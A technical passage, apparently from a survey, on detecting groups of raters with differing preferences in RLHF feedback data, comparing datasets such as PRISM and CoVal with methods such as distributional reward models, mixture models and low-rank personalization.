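Repeating a question to the same raters can distinguish the two populations of 400 described earlier, but only if the scattered raters in Population 2 change their answers. For any given pair in either population, 70% of raters prefer the alphabetically earlier item, so different raters disagree 42% of the time. If everyone in Population 1 answers consistently, τ is 0.84. If the 240 scattered raters in Population 2 choose afresh each time, the average rater's two answers differ 30% of the time and τ is only 0.24. But if each of those 240 has a fixed, idiosyncratic order, τ is 0.84 in both populations, and telling them apart requires either several comparisons from each person or a complete ranking.

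### Linked answers and larger choices

Shirali and colleagues proved that no method can learn from anonymous comparisons how responses rank by average utility if there are at least two responses and two types of rater. Their only other assumption is that a rater's chance of choosing a response changes smoothly with the difference in utility between the two responses. They also proved that methods that minimise an average loss over the data points, as most training does, can't learn from anonymous data how much that difference varies across raters.

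Linking pairs of comparisons made by the same person is enough to estimate the variation. Shirali and colleagues train a network to predict the chance that one person would give a particular pair of answers. The two comparisons can come from different prompts, and the network then has to generalise to the same comparison made twice. If J₁ is the predicted chance of choosing X both times and J₂ the chance of choosing X and then Y, the estimated variance in utility differences is

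$$V = \frac{J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2}{\text{slope}^2}$$

where the slope is that of the logistic curve at the average utility difference. The numerator is the variance of p, so it equals τ/4. In the example with 90% and 10%, J₁ is 0.41 and J₂ is 0.09, which gives a numerator of 0.16 and an estimate of 2.56. The true variance is 4.83. The formula treats the logistic curve as a straight line, so it understates strong disagreements like this one.

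Feedback data can do without linked answers if raters choose among at least three responses. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) assumes that a rater's utility for a response is a weighted sum of known features, such as length and politeness, and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model extended to several options. If half the raters have one set of weights and the other half have the opposite weights, every comparison of two responses comes out 50–50, as it would if nobody cared about the features.

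A third response can expose the difference. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer are evenly spaced in length. One camp gains 2 points of utility for each step towards the short answer, and the other gains 2 for each step towards the long one. These are their combined first choices:

| Population | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent to length | 33% | 33% | 33% |
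| Half like short answers, half like long ones | 44% | 12% | 44% |

Few people in either camp choose the medium answer, though it wins half of its pairwise comparisons against each of the others.

Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from a 2012 econometrics paper. If an unlimited number of raters each choose once from three or more responses, their choices determine the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that the features vary freely in a region around zero, and that extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages, variances and higher moments to determine it. It also requires that the weights are unrelated to the responses a rater sees, which is doubtful when raters write their own prompts. It is not known whether anything similar holds without the weighted-sum assumption.

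Choices among three phrases gave a modest gain over pairs in a test on artificial raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each rater made one choice. Models trained on the three-way choices predicted the preferences of both opposed types with 58.4% accuracy, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% for models trained on pairs. Models given the true types and plenty of data reached 76.0% and 77.3%.

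The theorem recovers how common each type is but doesn't identify each rater's type, so the two-block method can't use this shortcut. In the example, someone who chose the medium answer is equally likely to belong to either camp.

### Why one comparison isn't enough

The method accepts a table with only two items, but its output is then useless. The best block is whichever response more raters prefer. Raters who prefer it score 1 and the rest score −1, so the first group is the majority and the second is the minority. Both groups are always perfectly coherent, with a crossing index of 0%. This would be true even if 1,000 raters chose by coin toss and split 510 to 490.

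Adding more comparisons helps us find rater subgroups only if we know who made each one. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the shorter of two answers to one question, and 60% prefer the shorter answer to another. The fraction who preferred the shorter answer both times could be anything from 20% to 60%. At 60%, the raters form two camps that disagree on both questions. At 20%, nobody prefers the longer answer both times, and most raters switch. Both cases produce the same two percentages, but a code identifying each rater would distinguish them.

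### What the public datasets record

Besides rater codes, the method needs many raters judging the same items and a full ranking from each. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly at Meta, introduces Community Alignment, a dataset with 3,603 raters in five countries, and compares it with PRISM and HH, a collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer kind of dataset from OpenAI, in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked responses to value-laden prompts.

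| Dataset | Rater codes | Raters per prompt | Judgments per rater | What a rater records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | No | 1 | Unknown | Better of two |
| PRISM | Yes | 1 | 19 (median) | A score for each response |
| Community Alignment | Yes | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | 67 (median) | Favourite of four |
| CoVal | Yes | About 17 on average | About 18 on average | Order of four, with ties |

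The median rater took part in 26 conversations in Community Alignment and six in PRISM, and most conversations contain several judgments.

PRISM's scores run from 1 to 100, so they rank all the responses a rater saw. Community Alignment has the advantage of shared prompts, but its raters pick only a favourite, and *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that this leaves the order of the other three responses unknown.

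NVIDIA's HelpSteer scores each response on several qualities, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) found 7,497 prompts in it with at least four responses. But those scores give one ranking per quality, and the method needs one per rater. Its successor, HelpSteer2, at first contained only scores averaged across five annotators. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), an update added the individual annotations. These could show how much the annotators disagreed on a response, but grouping annotators also requires an ID for each person that stays the same across responses. Developers' private data may be better or worse. The same paper cites an analysis which found that reports on major models had almost stopped describing annotators after 2022.

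The choice of responses matters as much as the record-keeping, because raters with different values have little to disagree about if all the responses express the same values. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from 21 language models to everyday prompts. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response that expressed traditional values, and 30% contained one that emphasised economic and physical security. When the researchers asked a model for four responses that represented diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%. They used this technique for Community Alignment. OpenAI also generated CoVal's responses from different points of view.

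Such responses make rater subgroups easier to see, but the designers have partly chosen what the subgroups will disagree about. If raters split cleanly between religious and secular answers, that wouldn't show that religion divides users on ordinary responses, which might differ mainly in length or accuracy.

### Ranking the responses to one prompt

The most direct table has one row per rater and one column for each response to a shared prompt. It requires no assumption that tastes carry over between topics, but each rater has to rank every response.

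Feedback data must record more than each rater's favourite response. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (2026) starts from the fact that a choice from a menu reveals only how the chosen item compares with the others. A rater who picks A from four responses could rank the other three in any of six orders. If we treat those three as tied, A gets 3 points and the others get 1 each.

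Suppose 40 raters pick A, 30 pick B, 20 pick C and 10 pick D. The block of A and B has the largest sum, 70, so the first group is everyone who picked A or B. If 50 raters had picked A and only 20 had picked B, the block of A alone would have the largest sum, 75, and the first group would be everyone who picked A. The crossing index is 50% in the first case and 0% in the second, whatever the raters think of the other responses. The method only sorts raters by their first choices, so counting those choices would be just as informative for Community Alignment's 2,582 shared prompts.

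CoVal's rankings are suitable, and some are easy to analyse by hand. One prompt asks whether people should stop eating beef. Response A weighs the considerations and leaves the decision to the reader. B stresses personal freedom, C defends beef's place in many cultures, and D tells people to stop for the animals' sake. Fourteen raters ranked them by personal preference:

| Ranking | Raters | Score with A and B preferred |
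|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 4 | 0.67 |
| B, A, C, D | 4 | 0.67 |
| A, B, then C and D tied | 2 | 0.67 |
| A and B tied, then C and D tied | 1 | 0.67 |
| C, B, A, D | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, D, B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then C and D tied, then A | 1 | 0 |

The block of A and B sums to 22, and the next best block sums to 17. Eleven raters form a coherent group with a crossing index of 0%. If all 14 raters had ranked at random, only about two would have put both A and B above C and D, so the agreement is real. The other three raters have little in common and would go into the noisy group.

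The contest for first place is much closer. Seven raters prefer A, six prefer B and one ties them. A leads B by 2.32 to 2.25 on the Borda scale, so a single rater could change the winner. The split doesn't show this, because A and B are in the same block.

CoVal also records evidence about its outliers, since raters explained their choices and ranked the responses a second time by what would be best for the world. The rater who put C first in the personal ranking put it last in the second, complaining that C had nothing to do with giving up meat. The rater may have been distinguishing personal taste from public benefit, or may have made a mistake. The rater who put A last had called all four responses unacceptable because people deserve good things, an objection that hardly applies to B's defence of eating what you like.

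Fourteen raters are far too few to find a minority of 5%. At 500 raters per item, as in the sushi survey, four responses would need 2,000 raters, about twice as many as took part in CoVal. Combining prompts doesn't fix this, because each prompt has its own four responses. Raters also have few prompts in common. If OpenAI assigned each person 18 of the 986 prompts at random, two raters would share about a third of a prompt on average.

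This depends more on a study's design than on its cost. CoVal contains 18,384 personal rankings from 1,012 raters. If all of them had ranked responses to the same 18 prompts, the study would have needed about the same number of rankings and had 250 raters per response. But it would have covered far fewer topics, and OpenAI wanted to collect criteria for many kinds of question.

### Ranking whole models

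Raters who judged different prompts may still have judged responses from the same models. PRISM's first-turn responses came from 21 models, so we could give each rater a row of 21 win rates and convert it to a ranking. Using ranks removes differences in how people use the 100-point scale.

This assumes that a rater who likes a model on one topic will like it on others. PRISM's raters started their own conversations, so a group might favour one model only because its members asked the kind of question that model answers well.

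PRISM's later turns distort win rates because all their candidate responses come from the model that won the first turn. Each later comparison gives that model both a win and a loss, which pulls its win rate towards 50%. If a model beats three rivals in the first turn and two later turns each compare a pair of its own responses, its win rate falls from 100% to 71%. The losing models' rates don't change. An analyst should therefore use only the first turn, which leaves about six judgments for the median rater.

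The median rater makes six judgments. If each conversation starts with four of the 21 models picked at random, that rater never sees about six of the models and compares only 33 of the 210 possible pairs. Two such raters have about five pairs in common.

Giving unseen models the midpoint score, as is usual, can make raters who agree completely look like separate camps. Suppose 300 raters all rank four models in the order A, B, C, D, from best to worst. A hundred have compared only A with B, a hundred only B with C, and a hundred only C with D. Each winner scores half a point above the midpoint and each loser half a point below.

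The block of A and C then has a sum of 100, while no other block has more than 50. The first group contains the 200 raters who compared A with B or C with D, and it passes the coherence test. The 100 raters who compared B with C preferred B, so they have negative scores and form the second group, which means the method has sorted the raters by which models they saw.

Filling the gaps with predictions is more promising. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) estimates every rater's score for every item from partial comparisons. It assumes that a few hidden features of the items explain the scores, and that chance alone determines which pairs each rater compares. PRISM's first turn may come close to meeting the second assumption, but its later turns violate it. Some arrangements of items also leave raters' preferences undetermined even after every possible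 comparison, as *One for All* (2022) shows for a model in which raters prefer items close to their own ideal point.

Filling gaps with predictions also makes the test of coherence partly circular. *Nonparametric Preference Completion* (2017) proves that, roughly, a correct completion must agree with the observed data and give the same ranking to raters whose hidden characteristics are close. That is sensible for recommending films, but if we then look for groups in the completed table, some raters will agree because the algorithm copied their answers from one another. The crossing index would be too low, and an unusual rater with few recorded answers would look like an ordinary member of the nearest group. It would be fairer to test the groups on answers withheld before the gaps were filled.

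### Ranking traits

The last option is to use response traits, such as brevity, caution or warmth, as the items. For each rater, we compare how often the chosen response had a trait with how often the rejected ones did, then rank the traits by the difference. This can use almost all the data, since the same traits recur across different prompts and models.

Chidambaram and colleagues give the minimum amount of data needed from each rater. If a rater's utility is a weighted sum of features, that rater's comparisons determine the weights as long as the comparisons are varied enough and at least as numerous as the features. But this result assumes that we know the rater's exact probability of choosing each response, and a single choice provides much less information.

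Suppose a rater truly favours one trait 60% of the time and another 50% of the time, and half of the rater's choices are informative about each. With 67 choices, the median for Community Alignment raters, the estimated ranking would put the two traits in the wrong order about one time in five. With PRISM's 19, it would do so about one time in three. Rankings this noisy would contain a lot of the scatter that produced a false second group in Population 2.

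Traits that tend to occur together are also hard to separate. If most cautious responses in a dataset are also long, a group that likes caution will appear to like length. The traits also have to be labeled. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge which of two responses better expressed a given value, and it was right in 80% to 91% of test cases, depending on the value and the language.

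CoVal avoids some of this guesswork by asking people directly. After ranking the responses to a prompt, each participant rated six criteria for a good response from −10 to 10 and could add others. The ratings of those six criteria could fill a rater-by-trait table for one prompt, but only the participants who added the other criteria rated them. To build a table covering many prompts, an analyst would have to merge criteria with similar meanings, and the rater groups could depend on how the analyst merged them.

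Zhang and colleagues' survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries shows how missing entries can affect a table of traits. Each participant saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose among four responses to each. Three came from a curated set, one at each end of a value dimension and one in the middle, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. Most prompts concerned one of two dimensions from Inglehart's later work: traditional versus secular values, and security versus self-expression. A participant's score on a dimension was the average position of their chosen responses, from 0 to 1.

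The main analysis left out every choice of the default answer, because that answer usually leaned towards secular values or self-expression. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Including these choices moved the scores towards self-expression, so the raters' apparent values depend on how the analyst treats the default. Without them, the average American's scores rest on only five or six choices, about three per dimension.

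Zhang and colleagues found that most scores clustered around the middle, with a substantial share of people in every quadrant, and concluded that preferences vary widely within each country. They may well be right, but random choices would produce a similar pattern. With three choices on a dimension, about 74% of people choosing at random would score at most one-third or at least two-thirds.

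## Reward models that represent differences among raters

The two-block method needs many raters to rank the same responses in full, and feedback datasets rarely contain such rankings. Researchers have instead changed reward models to preserve some of the disagreement in the comparisons developers already collect. Some methods give each response a range of scores to show how contested it is. Others keep track of individual raters, which makes them more like seriation.

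### A range of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL) alongside their Borda theorem. In its simplest version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the response's score for a random rater follows a bell curve with that mean and spread. The chance that a beats b is the chance that a draw from a's curve is higher than a draw from b's. The loss for a comparison that a won is

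$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. A second version replaces the bell curve with a fixed grid of possible scores and gives each one a probability.

Suppose two responses both have a mean score of 0, but raters broadly agree on the first (σ = 1) and are divided on the second (σ = 3). Each is compared with a weak opponent with a mean of −2 and a strong one with a mean of 2, both with σ = 1. The first response beats the weak opponent 92% of the time and the strong one 8% of the time, while the second beats them 74% and 26% of the time. Both responses average a 50% win rate across the two opponents, so a standard reward model would give them the same score, but DPL can give them different spreads.

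DPL therefore uses information in the pairwise shares that the Borda scale discards, but it can't use anything beyond the shares, because its loss treats every comparison separately and ignores who made it. It would produce the same output for Population 1, which has two opposed camps, as for Population 2, which has one camp and 240 scattered raters.

To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the explained variance:

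$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means across responses}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average of } \sigma^2}$$

An r² of 1 means that the responses account for all the variation in scores. DPL attributes the unexplained share, 1 − r², to hidden context.

They tested this on HH's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. With a mean and variance per response, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The grid version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively. Mixing the two criteria lowered r² in both versions of DPL, but its level depends heavily on the version, so a developer couldn't tell from a single value of 0.53 whether a dataset contained hidden groups.

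The second experiment used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, the researchers checked whether the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. They also tried a cautious rule that compares responses by the 1st percentile of their score distributions. If a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a σ of 2, its 1st percentile is −2.65. A safe answer with a mean of 1 and a σ of 0.5 has a 1st percentile of −0.16, so the rule ranks the safe answer higher despite its lower mean.

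| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and variance | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious rule | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, grid | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious rule | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

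The whole improvement came from the cautious rule, since without it both versions of DPL did worse than the standard model. The best result, 13.4%, came with a helpfulness accuracy two points below the standard model's.

The hidden groups in these experiments were two sets of labelling instructions, not two kinds of people. Caution is sensible when some raters consider an answer dangerous, but in the college-admissions example, a rule based only on the bottom of the distribution would leave out the grant and hurt the same students as before.

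### Where a bell curve hides two camps

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons alone can't determine the scale of DPL's means and spreads. Doubling every μ and σ leaves the predicted choices unchanged. This doesn't change r², because it is a ratio. But raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt's scores could have their own scale and starting point, which would change r² over many prompts.

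Their remedy adds two yes-or-no labels per response, showing whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the chances of passing each threshold, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1+\sigma z_1$$

If the thresholds are −1 and 1, a response that passes the first for 84% of raters and the second for 16% has a μ of 0 and a σ of 1. In practice, Fang and colleagues took the labels from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. These give each response one overall score, so the labels can fix the scale but don't show how much people disagree.

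The bell curve also fits poorly when raters split into camps. Suppose 47.5% of raters value a response at 3, another 47.5% value it at −3 and the rest value it at 0. Then 52.5% pass the low threshold and 47.5% pass the high one, so the formula gives a σ of about 16, although the true standard deviation is 2.9. The curve also peaks at 0, where only 5% of the raters are.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, do not assume that the scores for a response follow a bell curve. Their network starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a score. Repeating this 32 times with fresh noise produces 32 scores, which can gather around several values. They compared the results with HelpSteer2, where several people rated each response from 0 to 4. The model's helpfulness scores formed separate clusters for 63.2% of responses that received both low and high ratings, but also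 for 37.6% of responses whose ratings were at most one point apart.

The human ratings formed separate clusters for 28.2% of responses, which Wang and colleagues interpret as structured disagreement. But a few ratings can look clustered by chance. Suppose three raters each toss a coin four times and rate a response by the number of heads. The distribution has a single peak at 2, yet 32% of responses would have an unused rating between two used ones. With five raters the figure would be 24%, but the ratings would also be much more spread out than those in HelpSteer2. How strongly the 28.2% supports the interpretation of structured disagreement therefore depends on how many people rated each response.

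### Correcting each rater's use of the scale

Raters can also disagree about scores because they use the rating scale differently. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, corrects for this without retraining the reward model. It starts with a reward model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons and, for each rater, finds the straight line that best converts the model's scores into that rater's own ratings. The line's offset measures how generous the rater is, and its slope measures how strongly the rater's ratings respond to the model's scores.

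A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so PEBS pulls it towards the average line for all raters. The rater's own estimate gets the weight

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V}$$

where τ² is how much the true values vary between raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. (This τ² is unrelated to the thresholds above.) Suppose generosity has a variance of 100 between raters and a single rating has a noise variance of 500. With five ratings, V is 100 and the weight is 0.5, so the method treats someone who seems 16 points more generous than average as 8 points more generous. With 20 ratings the weight is 0.8 and the adjustment is about 13 points.

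Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters, predicting scores that the fit had not used:

| Correction | Typical error on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% compared with a single line for all raters. Correcting only the offsets reduced it by 7.46%, so most of the gain comes from learning which raters give high marks. The correction starts to help at about five ratings per person, whereas fitting a separate line for each rater takes about 20. Raj also reports that the correction made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters, and warns that pulling estimates towards the average may hide unusual raters who have few ratings.

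When a rater's slope is positive, PEBS doesn't change which response the rater is predicted to prefer, because the straight line keeps the scores in the same order. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% both with PEBS and with one line for everyone. A negative slope would indicate a rater whose order is opposite to the reward model's, such as the DCBA raters in Population 1. Only one PRISM rater had a negative slope after the correction. This is weak evidence against groups with opposite preferences, because the slope summarizes all of a person's ratings. Someone who prefers short answers but dislikes nonsense as much as everyone else would still have a positive slope.

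### Sorting raters during training

A mixture model trains several reward functions at once and identifies which raters follow each. The usual procedure is expectation-maximisation (EM), and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a version adapted from earlier work. The analyst chooses the number of groups and gives each one a starting reward function. The algorithm puts each rater in the group whose function makes that rater's choices most probable, then refits each group's function to its members' choices. It repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

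Suppose one group's function gives the shorter answer an 80% chance of winning and the other's gives it 20%. If a rater chose the shorter answer in five of six comparisons, those choices are 256 times as likely under the first function as under the second. With one comparison, the ratio is only four to one. The comparisons can come from different prompts, so EM can use data that the two-block method can't. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) tested EM on artificial user groups and reported that every user was in the right cluster after the fourth round.

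The raters in that test belonged to real groups, but EM can also report groups that don't exist. Suppose every rater makes five choices between a short and a long answer by tossing a coin. If EM starts with one function that favours short answers and an equal and opposite one that favours long answers, half the raters go into each group. Members of the first group chose short answers 69% of the time on average, and members of the second 31%. Refitting the functions to these shares doesn't move any rater to the other group, so the algorithm stops and reports two groups with opposite preferences.

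A softer version avoids this problem by giving each rater partial membership of each group, according to the probability that the rater belongs to it. With many raters, its best fit to the coin-tossers has both groups choosing short answers half the time. Soft mixtures would also handle the two populations of 400 well. With complete rankings and two groups specified, a Plackett–Luce mixture could fit Population 1 as camps of 70% and 30%, and Population 2 as a camp of 40% and a group of 60% with no preference. The two-block method divided that 60% among its groups.

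Some mixture models group comparisons instead of raters. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) trains language models without a separate reward model, applying soft EM to small random batches of comparisons. In *MiCRo* (2025), Shen, Yao and colleagues train several Bradley–Terry models by ordinary gradient descent and weight each one according to the prompt. They prove that if raters come from several groups, the lowest loss a single Bradley–Terry model can reach rises with the variance between the groups' choices.

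Without rater codes, however, MiCRo's training loss depends only on the weighted average of the models' predictions, so any separation must come from patterns across prompts and responses. Shen and colleagues also built two of their training sets by converting ratings of different qualities into comparisons and mixing them, so the groups in those data were again criteria rather than people.

*RE-PO* (2025) uses EM to estimate reliability, which makes it the nearest equivalent to the two-block method's search for outliers. It assumes one correct preference for each pair, and each rater reports it with a personal probability η. If P is the model's chance that X is truly better, a rater chooses X with probability

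$$\eta P + (1-\eta)(1-P)$$

The algorithm estimates how likely each recorded choice is to be correct, sets each rater's η to the average estimate for that rater's choices, and updates the model.

In Population 1, if the model settles on the majority's order, the DCBA raters get an η near zero. Under the formula, their choice of D over A then counts as evidence that A is better, so a consistent minority adds support for the majority's order. A rater who answers at random gets an η near one half and has almost no influence. The η estimates could help an analyst distinguish these two kinds of rater, but the method would misuse the minority's answers.

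### A set of weights for each rater

Low-rank models don't sort raters at all. They learn a few shared base rewards, perhaps one for brevity and one for formality, and give each rater a weight on each of them:

$$\text{reward}_i(\text{response}) = \sum_{k} w_{ik}\,\phi_k(\text{response})$$

Here φₖ is the k-th base reward and wᵢₖ is rater i's weight on it. The Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between two responses' rewards as its input. Training fits both the base rewards and the weights to the recorded choices. "Low-rank" refers to the table of all raters and comparisons, which the model reproduces from a small number of columns.

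With one base reward, each rater's weight gives them a position on a line, much as seriation does. In Population 1, a base reward that decreases from A to D would fit every rater if the majority had positive weights and the minority had negative ones. Three base rewards could represent the four groups that no line could fit (ABCD, BACD, ABDC and BADC). The first would put A and B above C and D, the second would separate A from B, and the third C from D.

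*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) assumes that several identified users have judged each prompt, which rules out much existing data. *LoRe* (2025) makes the main practical advance by keeping the base rewards fixed and learning only the weights for a new user, so a few examples are enough to begin.

Weights estimated from a few examples can also be misleading. Someone who prefers short answers 70% of the time would choose them in all six of six comparisons about 12% of the time, and the best-fitting weight on brevity would then be as large as the method allows. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for estimating each user's weights separately and as single values. Its own method accounts for patterns shared between users and uncertainty in the weights.

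To get groups from a low-rank model, an analyst has to cluster the weights afterwards. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) found that this kind of two-stage approach works poorly when each person has given little feedback, because errors in the individual estimates carry over into the clusters. Its method learns the clusters and their reward models together, pooling feedback within each cluster, and recovered user groups better as the number of clusters grew.

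### Needs, groups and outliers

| Method | What it needs | Does it name groups? | Does it flag outliers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-block seriation | Complete rankings of the same items by many identified raters | Yes, with a list of members | Yes, but the cutoff is the analyst's |
| DPL | Anonymous comparisons | No | No, only contested responses |
| Diffusion reward model | Scores or comparisons | No | No, only contested responses |
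| PEBS | At least five scores from each identified rater | No | Only through an unusual offset or slope |
| EM mixture of raters | Several comparisons from each identified rater, and a chosen number of groups | Yes | Not unless one group is reserved for random choices |
| RE-PO | Comparisons with rater codes | No | Yes, but a minority can look unreliable |
| Low-rank model | Comparisons with rater codes, preferably on shared prompts | Only after separate clustering | Only after separate analysis of the weights |

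For most existing feedback, a soft mixture is a better choice than seriation. It can use incomplete comparisons on different prompts, and an analyst can add a group whose members choose at random to account for outliers. But seriation's output, a block of items and a count of reversed pairs, is easier to check by hand than the parameters of several neural networks. Seriation also doesn't require the analyst to choose the number of groups in advance.

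### Rater clusters in real feedback

Most successful recoveries of rater groups used artificial data, but a few studies have clustered real people. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) sorted annotators into three clusters by which tweets they labelled sexist, then trained a separate model for each cluster. Among the English-language annotators, cluster membership was not significantly associated with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. There were 174 men and 174 women in total, with nearly equal numbers of each in every cluster.

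With 348 people in three equal clusters, a test of this kind would usually detect a difference as large as one cluster being 60% women and another 40%, but it could easily miss smaller ones. The result is also weak evidence about whether the clusters are stable, because clusters formed from chance differences in the annotators' answers would be unrelated to demographics too. To test for stability, researchers would need to sort the same people again using new tweets.

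The evidence from PRISM, which uses chatbot responses rather than tweets, is similar. Raj compared raters' offsets and slopes with six characteristics, including age, region, education and political orientation. Only gender had a significant relationship after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in offsets. Offsets and slopes describe how people use the rating scale, so these results don't rule out demographic differences in what people prefer.

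*P-GenRM* (2026) groups users into prototypes and uses them when it scores responses. Raj reports that it predicts PRISM scores better than PEBS does when the test withholds one whole conversation at a time. This suggests that grouping users helps, but the two methods differ in many other ways, so the prototypes may not explain all of the improvement. Separately, *P-GenRM* gave a language-model judge a written persona of the user, which raised the judge's accuracy only slightly, from 62.4% to 64.0%.

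### What to do with a recovered group

The most direct use of a rater group is to train a reward model for it. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) presents this as a compromise between one model for everyone, which fits many people badly, and one per person, which is impractical. Group models require more training and storage than a single model, and each has less data. For a group with 5% of the raters, the margin of error is about 4.5 times as large as for the full sample.

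The chatbot must also work out which group a new user belongs to. Shen and colleagues do this by multiplying each reward model's weight by a factor that grows with how well it predicted the user's latest choice. If two models start with equal weights, and one gives each of the user's choices a probability of 80% while the other gives it 20%, three choices can raise the better model's weight to 98%. Shirali and colleagues point out that a single chatbot for everyone may still be preferable where truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

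If everyone has to share a chatbot, developers can protect the worst-off group. *MaxMin-RLHF* estimates a reward for each group and trains the language model to maximise the lowest one. In one experiment, this model had win rates of 57.8% for one artificial group and 55.6% for the other, whereas a model trained on a single reward did relatively badly for the minority group.

Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons don't determine which group is worst off. Suppose group 1 gives response X a reward of 2 and Y a reward of 0, while group 2 gives them 0 and 1. The lowest reward is 0 for both responses. Adding 5 to all of group 2's rewards doesn't change which response it prefers, but it raises X's lowest reward to 2, so X wins. Adding 5 to group 1's rewards instead of group 2's makes Y win. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards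 avoids this problem, and they recommend the average over raters.

Borda scores don't have this problem, because their total is fixed, though they ignore how strongly people feel. Applying them to the groups that the two-block method found in the two populations shows what happens when a group is false:

| Use of the groups | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them and pool the raters | A | A |
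| Give each group its favourite | A for 280, D for 120 | A for 240, C or D for 80 |
| Maximise the lower group's Borda score | B or C | C |

In Population 1, B or C is a reasonable compromise between real camps. In Population 2, protecting 80 raters who don't form a camp gives everyone C, even though 70% of raters prefer A. Separate rewards reduce the harm from this mistake. If the 80 raters had answered at random, giving them C or D would do them little harm and wouldn't affect anyone else.

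Averaging the groups' rewards is less sensitive to false groups, but it gives more weight to groups that choose more consistently. A Bradley–Terry model assigns a reward gap of 1 point to a group that picks its favourite 73% of the time and 2.9 points to one that picks it 95% of the time. The second group gets almost three times the influence per person, whether its members feel more strongly or are just more careful.

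Shirali and colleagues also found a way to train a language model directly towards the average, if someone from every group judges each pair. It uses only the pairs on which all the groups agree. This works because the odds that a unanimous vote favours Y over X are the product of the groups' odds, so their logarithm is the sum of the groups' utility differences. Suppose group 1 values X by 1 point more than Y, and group 2 values Y by 3 points more than X. Unanimous votes for Y are then 7.4 times as common as unanimous votes for X, which correctly reflects Y's total advantage of 2 points. But the groups agree only 29% of the time, so the method discards most of the data, and it would usually discard more with more groups. They proved that no loss function of this kind can use the rest and still guarantee the right answer.

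Developers can also use a different voting rule. An and Du describe training losses as implicit rules for combining preferences, so changing the loss or the labels can change the rule. Training on majority verdicts, for example, replaces Borda with Copeland but treats a 51% majority like a 99% one. It wouldn't help the minority in Population 1, because A beats every rival by 70% to 30% and would still win. A rule that elects two winners could choose A and D, giving every rater their first choice, but the chatbot would then have to offer two answers or ask the user which kind they want.
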